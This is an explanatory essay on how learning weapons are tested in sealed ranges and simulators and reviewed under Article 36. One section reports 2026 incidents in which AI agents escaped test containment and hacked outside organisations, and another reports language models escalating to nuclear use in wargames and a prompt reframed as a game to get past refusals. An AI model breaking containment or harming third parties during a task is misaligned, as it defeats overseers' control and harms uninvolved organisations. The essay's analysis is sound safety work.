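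A board of inquiry blamed a failure in the mechanism that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that both the board and the police ruled out a software fault. Engelbrecht gives a different figure for the burst, eight shells in two seconds.

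On either figure, a supervisor with a stop button could have done very little, so something physical had to prevent the barrel from turning. Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops meant to do this were apparently missing. He was not part of the inquiry, which found no negligence. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, later asked why the gun's other safety pins had not kept it within its firing area. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, he demanded that the government publish the completed report.

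Successful firing had not revealed the problem. Two days before the accident, another battery had carried out the same exercise, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns. If the army had picked those eight at random from its 48 guns, and the ten pins had already sheared, the chance that at least one of the eight had a sheared pin would be about 87%. So a gun with this fault could probably fire hundreds of rounds without an accident. Inspecting the pins would have been a much better test than firing more rounds. A warning from the other country would have been better still, but such warnings are less likely if armed forces and manufacturers keep secret everything that happens on a range.

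The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat from a different manufacturer hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the sea during another Navy test. People familiar with the programme described the collision as one of a series of setbacks. Testing each type of boat alone would probably not reveal the danger of one boat stalling in another's path.

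In all three accidents, the reported harm was to people or equipment taking part. The seals held in the sense that nobody outside was hurt, but they did not protect the soldiers beside the gun or the captain of the support boat. A learning weapon can have the same mechanical faults and can also behave in ways its crew has never seen. A range should therefore be safe against the worst the machine can physically do, whatever its software is supposed to do. For instance, a drone like the V2U can fly at least 40 km on full batteries, which would take it far outside a range that extends 10 km in every direction from the launch point. If engineers gave it a battery that lasts for only 8 km, no software mistake could take it over the boundary in still air.

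### When the boundary is a computer network

A small battery does not help contain a program that could reach the internet. In 2026, two leading AI companies had containment failures of this kind while testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

An investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

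Anthropic found its three incidents by looking back through its records, so a network boundary can fail without anyone noticing at the time. Such failures may also be very rare. If each incident involved a single run, about one run in 47,000 was affected, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of finding one. A military laboratory testing software on an isolated network would have the same difficulty. A few hundred uneventful runs would not be good evidence that the boundary works, so the laboratory would need people or equipment outside the boundary watching for anything that gets through.

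The incidents are much weaker evidence about what a learning weapon would do. They involved general-purpose agents that could write and run programs, and the tests were about hacking. Software like Centaur produces commands for flying an aircraft. If it can do nothing else, it cannot attack a computer network, however well it learns to fly. So the 2026 cases give little reason to think that a drone's flight software would break out of its simulator. They would be more relevant if an army used a general-purpose agent to plan missions or coordinate its drones, especially if the agent could also write programs and send messages.

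A sealed environment for weapons also has deliberate openings. Software leaves when an official approves it in step 5, and recordings from the field come in during step 6. If a drone has learned to bomb fuel tankers and none of the tests included a tanker, the faulty software will leave with official approval, without anyone breaking the seal. In the decoy example, an enemy could also put petrol inside inflatable launchers so that they burned like real ones, and engineers who trusted the recordings would teach the next version to bomb decoys. Engineers can reduce this risk by having people check a sample of the recordings, ideally against photographs from another source.

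### What sealing costs

The most obvious drawback is the expense. Search writes that DARPA's air-combat programme took tens of millions of dollars, years of work and hundreds of experts. Each round of flights required months of planning with dozens of organisations. One team, from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, flew a new type of software within six months, which was unusually fast. The schedule often left teams no time to try other approaches. Search has a reason to emphasise these problems, since he is presenting a cheaper alternative, a simulator he wrote in fewer than 300 lines of code. He used it to compare training methods and sensors in a week. But the task in his simulator is to fly down a tunnel without hitting the walls, which is very different from air combat.

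A controlled test can also leave out things that matter in a war. In the X-62A flights, the software did not have to find its opponent with a radar or a camera, because the other aircraft sent its data directly. Search estimates that this came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second, with false alarms and gaps. This made the flights simpler to run, but nobody was testing whether the software could cope with bad information.

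The safety measures can also make a weapon less effective. Guardrails began to take control away from the pilot well before the aircraft reached its minimum altitude, and Tetteh and Fleming's robots mostly stopped reaching their targets when the limits became strict. Engineers can relax the limits for the final version, but the weapon they release then behaves differently from the one they tested.

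The delay is harder to estimate. Live trials on a range would add to the two days of tests in the decoy example, particularly if several teams were waiting to use the range. An army could keep the delay short by repeating only some of the steps after a small change. If engineers have only added pictures of striped trucks to the training data, they might rerun the simulations and hardware tests but skip the trials with live bombs. They would have to be confident that the new pictures had not affected anything else the software does, which is difficult to know about a trained network without testing it.

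The United States can bear these costs more easily than a small country or a new company can. A drone manufacturer without its own range may find it cheaper to send its product to a unit at the front, as foreign companies can under the Test in Ukraine scheme. If governments required sealed tests but provided nowhere to run them, some companies would probably do the minimum in simulation and leave the rest of the testing to the first users. Shared ranges would help, though companies might not want competitors to watch their weapons fail, and governments would be even less willing to let other countries watch.

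## What can sealed tests show about behaviour in war?

Even on a well-equipped range, a test shows only how one version of a weapon behaved in the conditions the testers set up. How well the results predict behaviour in a war depends on how similar those conditions are to the war's, how many trials the testers ran and whether the software has changed since.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

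In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight companies entered software that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then fought a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality simulator. The software won all five dogfights (DARPA, 2020). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors.

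The contest was narrow, however. DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes a simple one-on-one fight with forward-facing guns, in the style of the Second World War. There were also only five fights, and a program with a 55% chance of winning each one would still win all five about 5% of the time.

The move to a real aircraft took a little over two years. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software onto the X-62A, the modified F-16, in early December 2022 and flew it several times within days. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A fought a crewed aircraft. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

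These flights show that software of this kind can control a real fighter in a close, fast fight. They show much less about how often it would fail, because the software changed over the 21 flights. Flying magazine reports that engineers updated it overnight and flew the new version the next morning. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. This is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, since engineers learn what to fix from each flight, but the final version may have flown only a few times.

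DARPA and the Air Force have since flown an F-16 modified under the VENOM programme. They automated its controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which makes such tests easier to repeat on ordinary aircraft.

The 2025 flights of Centaur, the AI pilot that Helsing trained in simulation, have the same weakness. Varying the starting distance, speed and angle was better than repeating one set-up, but there were only three flights. Even if nothing went wrong on any of them, software that fails on 63% of flights would have a 5% chance of doing as well. Each flight can include several mock engagements, but these share the same aircraft, much the same weather and probably the same software version, so they are less informative than the same number of separate flights.

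### A racing drone that beat three champions

Drone racing provides a much fuller record of how software trained in a simulator performs outside it. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that learned to race by trial and error in simulation. It then flew against three human champions on a real course. Each race was three laps of 75 metres, with seven gates per lap. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the human pilots had a week to practise.

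| Opponent | Races | Swift won | Swift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. It lost four races by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. So it lost almost a third of all its races through collisions. This cannot be seen from its 60% win rate, and how a weapon fails can matter more than how often it succeeds.

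These results required data from real flights as well as simulation. A controller trained only in a simulator performs poorly on real hardware, mainly because the real drone moves differently from the simulated one and has only a rough estimate of its own position. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the drone around the real course while a separate camera system recorded its exact position. They used these recordings to measure the errors in the drone's sensors and in the simulated physics, then added those errors to the simulator and trained the controller again.

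This is a good way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and a weapons laboratory could do the same on its own range. But the errors were specific to that drone, its sensors and that course. An army can rarely rehearse on the ground where it will fight, under the enemy's jamming.

Swift also depended on the course looking as it had in training. A change in lighting could make it fail, whereas the human pilots coped with such changes. The pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had never learned to do. Swift took no account of its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected finish even when it was far ahead and could have slowed down to avoid a crash.

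Later work has tried to train drones that do respond to opponents. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared drones trained by racing each other in simulation with drones trained another way. Neither group had any failures or collisions in simulation. On a real course there were some, but fewer among the drones trained by racing. Those drones also kept closer to their simulated speed, differing by an average of 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the others.

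One of the controllers transferred badly and lost to every opponent it met. The paper concludes that a drone's performance against a new opponent is hard to predict, because it depends on what the opponent does. The problem is milder in racing, where both drones fly the same course to the finish, than in war, where an enemy will look for whatever the weapon handles worst.

### Eight Marines and a detection system

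Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people by showing it Marines walking around. They then challenged eight Marines to approach and touch the system without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree and walked slowly forward.

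Scharre's story is an anecdote he heard from a DARPA official, not a published trial, but it illustrates a real weakness. The engineers could have tested the system on another thousand walking Marines and become very confident that it could detect them, without discovering that it missed somersaulting Marines, whom any human guard would have noticed at once.

But the Marines found the weakness in a test, before anyone relied on the system in a war. Testers can learn more from a closed range by inviting people to defeat the weapon in any way they like. Engineers can then add examples of boxes and somersaults to the training data, although other Marines may find a different way to defeat the system.

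### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so a failure in one does not make a failure in another more or less likely. The probability of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

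When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible in a simulator, but an army that ran ten live trials a day would need 300 days to reach 3,000. Most trials will therefore be simulated, and a bound calculated from simulated trials applies only to failures that the simulator can reproduce.

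The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose testers reach 3,000 trials by running 30 situations 100 times each. If the weapon always succeeds or always fails in a given situation, the repeats add nothing. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are. The risk is greater for software that works in many steps, because an early error affects every later step.

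A larger problem is that the calculation covers only the kinds of situation that the testers tried. Suppose the weapon fails in 0.1% of engagements under tested conditions. In the war, 2% of its engagements are unlike anything in the tests, and it fails in 20% of those. (Both numbers are invented.) Its overall failure rate is then

(0.98 × 0.001) + (0.02 × 0.20) = 0.00498, or about 0.5%

This is five times the tested rate, and four-fifths of the failures come from the 2% of engagements that are unfamiliar. More trials under the old conditions would hardly help, because the total failure rate would still be 0.4% even if the weapon never failed in those conditions. Testing new conditions would be more useful, as would building a weapon that holds its fire when it detects something unfamiliar. If it did so in half of the unfamiliar engagements, the total would fall to about 0.3%.

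The enemy also has some control over the 2% figure. Once soldiers discover that a cardboard box works, more of them will use one. If unfamiliar engagements rose to 30% of the total and the weapon still failed in a fifth of them, its overall failure rate would be about 6%. Engineers would then have to update the software.

After an update, the 3,000 clean trials are weaker evidence because they were run on a different version. How much weaker depends on how likely the update is to have broken something. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that it introduced a fault which causes failure in 2% of engagements. This adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% to the expected failure rate, doubling a rate of 0.1%. If the fault affects engagements of the kind being tested, 150 new trials have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Rarer faults take many more trials to find, and an army that updates its weapons every week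 may never have time to run them.

### Do simulations suit only simple weapons?

The draft text in the Geneva talks refers to testing with "realistic simulations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement delivered there in March, Stop Killer Robots objects that such tests can only indicate the behaviour of "simpler, deterministic" weapons, which always give the same output for the same input. The campaign thinks testers could not reliably assess more complex systems this way, and that many of those systems could not be under meaningful human control anyway. Colijn and Podar similarly argue that the draft places too much confidence in testing.

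Edwards Air Force Base takes nearly the opposite view and presents the X-62A's dogfights as proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely. That conclusion is too strong for 21 flights with safety pilots aboard and software that kept changing. Even if the same version had flown all 21 without a serious failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight.

Whether a system is deterministic matters less than either side suggests. A gun that scatters its shots at random inside a known cone is not deterministic, but testers can easily measure the scatter. An image-recognition network can be deterministic and still miss a Marine under a cardboard box, because nobody gave it that input during the tests.

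Complexity is a better reason to doubt sealed tests. If a weapon's behaviour depends on ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as rain or smoke, there are 1,024 combinations, and a simulator can try them all. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion. Testers can reduce the work by covering only the on/off combinations of each pair of conditions, which takes as few as eight carefully chosen trials for 30 conditions. This works well for faults that need only two conditions to appear, such as smoke and low sun, but it can miss a fault that needs five.

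Swift is a partial counterexample to the campaign's claim. Its neural network learned in simulation, yet it beat champions on a real course. But Kaufmann and colleagues needed real flights to correct the simulator, and the course stayed the same. Their success supports using simulation for narrow tasks in familiar places, which could include a ship's gun firing at missiles. It gives little support for using simulation to approve a drone that searches a city for targets.

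Simulation is also more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. So the campaign is right that a high score in a simulator does not make a complex weapon safe to use. But a complex weapon also has more faults to find, which is a reason to simulate more.

Those who favour testing can therefore argue for wider tests, with hostile testers and unfamiliar conditions, that continue after the weapon enters service. Continuous testing helps because it measures how the weapon performs in the war itself. Suppose an army decides in advance to withdraw a weapon after four failures in 1,000 engagements. If the weapon's true failure rate is 0.1%, the army has only about a 2% chance of withdrawing it by mistake. If the rate is 0.5%, as in the earlier example, the chance of withdrawal is about 74%.

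When weapons are tested in service, each failure may kill somebody, and someone has to notice the failure. Testing in service is therefore a poor substitute for tests on a range. It works better as a check on weapons that have already done well there.

### Wargames with language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are much more complex than a drone's flight software. Several researchers have tried to find out how these models would behave in a nuclear crisis by describing a situation to them and asking them to write what they would do. None of the models controlled a real weapon.

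In the longest of these experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side could see the other's choice before making its own.

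At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the game's accident simulation raised to all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when it had no deadline, mostly because it held back. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. If the deadlines caused this change, a test without them would have made GPT-5.2 look far more restrained than it is. Payne acknowledges, however, that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed.

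The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in a nuclear exchange, but the conditions for victory did not include civilian deaths. A model that played to win therefore had a reason to escalate that a real leader might not have.

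A larger study with a different design found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers, many of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to those questions, and to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22%.

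Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's figure is for whole games, and an average game had about 16 turns for each of two players, or 31 choices. If players had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. That is only half the rate Payne observed. The rest of the difference could come from the rules, the longer story, the different models or some combination.

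Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. On the questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

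Small changes in wording can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, the launch rate for the English prompt rose to 93%. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language.

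A wargame of this kind can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, and that its advice changes with things that shouldn't matter. Those findings are useful to an armed force considering such a model. But the wargame cannot establish how often the model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. If one added instruction can more than double the launch rate, the result for any single wording is a poor guide to the advice an officer would get by asking in their own words.

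It is also hard to know whether the models would treat a real crisis like a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. These experiments do not show that the models are more dangerous than people, because Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, and there is no comparable set of past crises in which leaders faced the same choices.

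These results show very little about weapons like Centaur or the V2U, which do not work by writing about strategy. The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders.

### Testing software that plans and remembers

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues investigate what such a promise could mean. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them. The table sets out five of the problems.

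| What testers want to know | Existing method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does it behave well across many situations? | Sort situations into classes and test a few from each | A dependable way to classify whole sequences of actions |
| Will it do the same again? | Repeat the test and compare results | Methods that allow for differences that grow from step to step |
| Are last month's results still valid? | Track software versions and test again after a change | A way to retest a system that has changed without an update |
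| Is it still pursuing the commander's aim? | Judge it against an aim fixed before the test | An agreed measure of when its aim has drifted |
| Do the parts work together? | Test the connections before fielding | Results that remain valid when agents or tools join later |

In one of their examples, software that assigns units to tasks proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and check only the harmless one.

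Another case involves software that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval force. The software stores its conclusions along with its sensor data, and passes both to the officer taking over the next watch without marking which is which. After a few weeks, this stored information may change how the software behaves. Nobody has installed a new version, so nothing prompts the navy to test it again.

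Richard and colleagues think existing methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but that narrower claims may be possible as newer methods mature. A navy might show, for instance, that the software works in one sea area with a fixed list of sensors, that a separate program blocks certain actions, and that the software's answers vary by a known amount. Repeated runs, like the five in the study by Jensen and colleagues, are a simple way to measure that variation. The navy could also set an expiry date for its test results and name somebody responsible for what remains uncertain.

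Richard and colleagues did not test any systems, and secret programmes may already have some of the methods they describe as missing. They leave open whether a human supervisor could understand such a system well enough to stop it in time. They exclude simpler machine learning, so their criticisms do not necessarily apply to a drone that only recognises vehicles.

If such a drone kept learning in combat, however, the problem of old results would apply. Each change would be an untested update, so the earlier trials would remain valid only if testers could show that every change stayed within fixed limits, like those on the ship's gun.

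## What legal review does a learning weapon need?

Before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers are supposed to check whether its forces could use it lawfully, and they rely on engineers and test results to learn what it does. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers have mostly assumed that a weapon will keep behaving as it did when they examined it.

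### Who has to review, and when

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not joined, though both review new weapons as a matter of policy. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers whether the duty also binds them as customary law. He sees two obstacles: the United States expressly denies that the duty is customary law, and most parties to the Protocol probably ignore it.

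The duty may also rest on Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions, which bind practically every state. The article requires states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions. Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking its weapons before it fields them, and Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, agree. But Buchan considers this duty narrower than Article 36, because it covers only humanitarian law and applies only shortly before a weapon enters service. Goussac and Liivoja point out that it is broader in another way, since it is not limited to "new" weapons or to the period before first use. A government whose drone learns in combat therefore could not avoid the duty by arguing that the drone was still the model its lawyers had approved last year.

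Article 36 applies at four stages. For the drone that hunts missile launchers, they would work like this:

- Study includes early research, even when a ministry pays a university or a company to do it. Buchan thinks the review can be fairly light at this stage.
- Development includes prototypes and trials, and usually calls for a closer review.
- Acquisition means getting the drone from a company or another government. The buyer must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's conclusions.
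- Adoption is entry into service. This review can be short if the earlier ones were thorough.

Lawyers would therefore be involved from the first step of the six-step sequence from simulation to the field, long before an official decides whether to release the software. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews gives a practical reason to start early. A state that waits can spend years paying for a weapon it is not legally allowed to use.

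Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could tell commanders to use it only in the first situation. Reviewers need to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

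Few governments seem to conduct these reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to do so below 20. If that number includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, at most 17 parties were known to comply, or about one in ten. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has described how nine countries carry out their reviews: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, including Britain and Germany. Other countries may review weapons without saying so.

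When governments were negotiating the Protocol, some wanted an international body to judge new weapons. The idea attracted little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier article by Goussac and Liivoja for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Each state therefore judges its own weapons, usually in secret. The ICRC thinks parties must tell each other about their procedures if asked, but need not disclose their conclusions about a particular weapon. Some governments have begun to share their procedures voluntarily. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, where officials presented their national practices.

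Even a rigorous national review can only apply the law as it stands. Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because a reviewer cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require. Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule requiring these reviews, similarly objects to leaving ethical questions about autonomous weapons to weapons reviewers.

### Reviewing behaviour that does not exist yet

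American reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle bullet is fairly easy to review because engineers can measure its accuracy and the wounds it causes, and other bullets of the same design will behave in much the same way.

A weapon that learns in service may behave differently next month. To approve it in advance for its whole life, a reviewer would have to foresee what it will encounter, how each event will change its software, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. If the software changes once a day and each change can take only three forms, there are 3³⁰ possible histories after 30 days, or about 206 trillion. Many of these would produce similar behaviour, but nobody could test enough of them to be sure that the weapon would always act lawfully, so the reviewer needs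 a limit that applies to all of them.

A legal review of an autonomous weapon also has to cover rules that reviewers usually leave to commanders. Whether a strike is proportionate depends on what is near the target at the time, so a reviewer of ordinary bombs does not try to assess this. But if software selects the target, the reviewer has to ask whether the weapon can be used in compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The standard the software should meet is unclear. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected an attacker to have a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and at least two states have told their forces to require "reasonable certainty". Software does not have beliefs, so a reviewer would have to turn these standards into an acceptable error rate.

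An error rate that is acceptable in one place may be too high in another. In the earlier example of the two roads, a reviewer could reasonably approve the software for the road with 100 military vehicles and refuse it for the road with ten. If a drone then learned to search different roads, it could operate outside the conditions of its approval even though its recognition software had not changed.

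Reviewers also have trouble finding out why the software behaves as it does. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain a weapon's good test results, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". This is somewhat overstated for a weapon with fixed software, because it is hard to pass thousands of varied trials by luck. The problem is more serious for a weapon that learns, because the old results are weaker evidence once the software has changed. An explanation of how the software recognises civilians would help the reviewer judge whether it still can.

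The manufacturer often has the best information about the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja note that trade secrets, fear of liability and military classification can all keep this information from reviewers, although the state still has the duty to review the weapon. Reviewers who cannot get satisfactory answers can restrict the weapon to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require constant human control. Buchan thinks they may have to reject the weapon if none of these measures is enough.

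### Reviewing the weapon again in the field

Many lawyers have concluded that reviews should continue after a learning weapon enters service. Vestner and Rossi discuss one form of continuing review, called "runtime verification", in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021). The state would first certify the weapon for a limited set of situations and acknowledge that its tests were incomplete. The developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections.

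Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from being used in the first place, and regular checks may not do that. If lawyers check a drone every Monday, and on Tuesday it learns to do something unlawful, it can keep doing it for six days before the next check.

Periodic reviews can still comply with Article 36 if each one covers what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. The reviewers must also be confident that the weapon will not learn anything else in the meantime. How often it needs review therefore depends on how fast it can change.

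The ship's gun that learns to correct its aim is a simple case. Reviewers have approved corrections of up to two degrees. Suppose the current correction is 0.8 degrees and the software can change it by at most 0.1 degrees a day. The gun cannot exceed the limit for at least

(2 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 12 days

so the next review has to take place within 12 days. If the correction could change by half a degree a day, the reviewers would have to come back within 2.4 days. If the gun has a mechanical stop at two degrees, it can never exceed the approved range, and the aim correction alone gives them no reason to return.

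A weapon doesn't need a new review when it only gets better at what the reviewers approved, as long as the learning doesn't increase the risk of unlawful harm. This kind of learning is called optimisation. For example, a weapon might learn to hit moving vehicles by aiming ahead of them. If a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and the projectile takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, the weapon should aim 30 metres ahead. It might start by aiming 20 metres ahead and miss, then gradually learn the right distance.

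Now suppose the same weapon learns that it destroys more vehicles if it fires when they are closer to civilians. The original reviewers assumed that it would fire only at vehicles at least 200 metres from civilians, and it has started firing at vehicles 50 metres from them. Its goal is still to destroy vehicles, but the risk to civilians has changed. A person has to decide whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions, so the weapon needs a new review. Designers could also prevent it from learning this, however much its hit rate would improve.

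Even learning to aim ahead could be a problem on a busy road, where a missed shot might hit the car in front.

The weapons-law scholar William Boothby similarly thinks it would be acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen limits that its designers set to comply with targeting law. For anything in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible result would be lawful. Arkin's "ethical adaptor" would be acceptable by this standard, because it can take weapons away from a robot during a mission but cannot restore them by itself.

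A single change in image recognition can fall on both sides of Boothby's line. Suppose a drone encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles and at first mistakes ten of them for military ones, including one ambulance. After a month of learning it mistakes only five, but four of those are ambulances. The drone has become better at sparing civilians overall, but a reviewer who looked only at the total would miss that it has become worse at sparing ambulances, to which the law gives special protection.

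### Thousands of weapons that have learned different things

Field reviews can work only if someone can limit what the weapon will learn. A simple device can enforce a limit on an angle or a range. But a rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian is only as reliable as the software that recognises civilians, and that software may be learning too.

The number of weapons causes a separate problem. If 2,000 drones run the same fixed software, reviewers can examine one version for all of them, but if each drone learns from its own missions, there may soon be 2,000 versions. If a team needs a day to review one drone, and each drone needs a review every 30 days, the army would need about 67 teams working every day, including on drones at the front.

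Checking a sample would save work, but it is a poor substitute for checking every drone when the drones differ. If 20 of the 2,000 have learned something unlawful, a random sample of 100 has about a 36% chance of missing all of them. Researchers have also looked at weapons that would test themselves and report when they had changed enough to need a review. This could help with simple quantities such as an aim correction, but a drone that has started mistaking ambulances for military trucks may be unable to detect the error. Drones that explode on impact or carry no radio could not report much.

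An army could pool what the drones learn and install the same update on all of them. Reviewers would then have one version to examine, and they could catch mistakes if they examined it before it took effect. But the drones would then run a series of fixed versions, and the army would have to wait for each review.

So field reviews are a realistic way to supervise a ship's gun with a mechanical stop, but not thousands of drones that each learn which vehicles to attack.

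### When does a change make a weapon new?

Armies also change weapons by hand, and they are doing it faster. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, McKee and Colclough, describes a scenario that experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers may need to update the software within hours. McKee and Colclough ask when such an update needs a new legal review.

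Under the US Army's rules, a legal opinion on a weapon stops being valid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. A new opinion normally has to come from one office of Army lawyers. McKee and Colclough think that office could not keep up with a war like the one in Ukraine. They suggest letting lawyers in combat units do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a basic system and letting commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also suggest using AI to help decide which reviews are most urgent.

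Buchan is more doubtful about reviews at the front. Article 36 allows a commander to carry one out with a legal adviser, but Buchan points out that the two may lack the technical knowledge to assess complex AI or be unable to reach anyone who has it. They may also not know enough about other relevant law, such as human rights law. Some weapons may therefore need to be reviewed by a team of specialists away from the battlefield.

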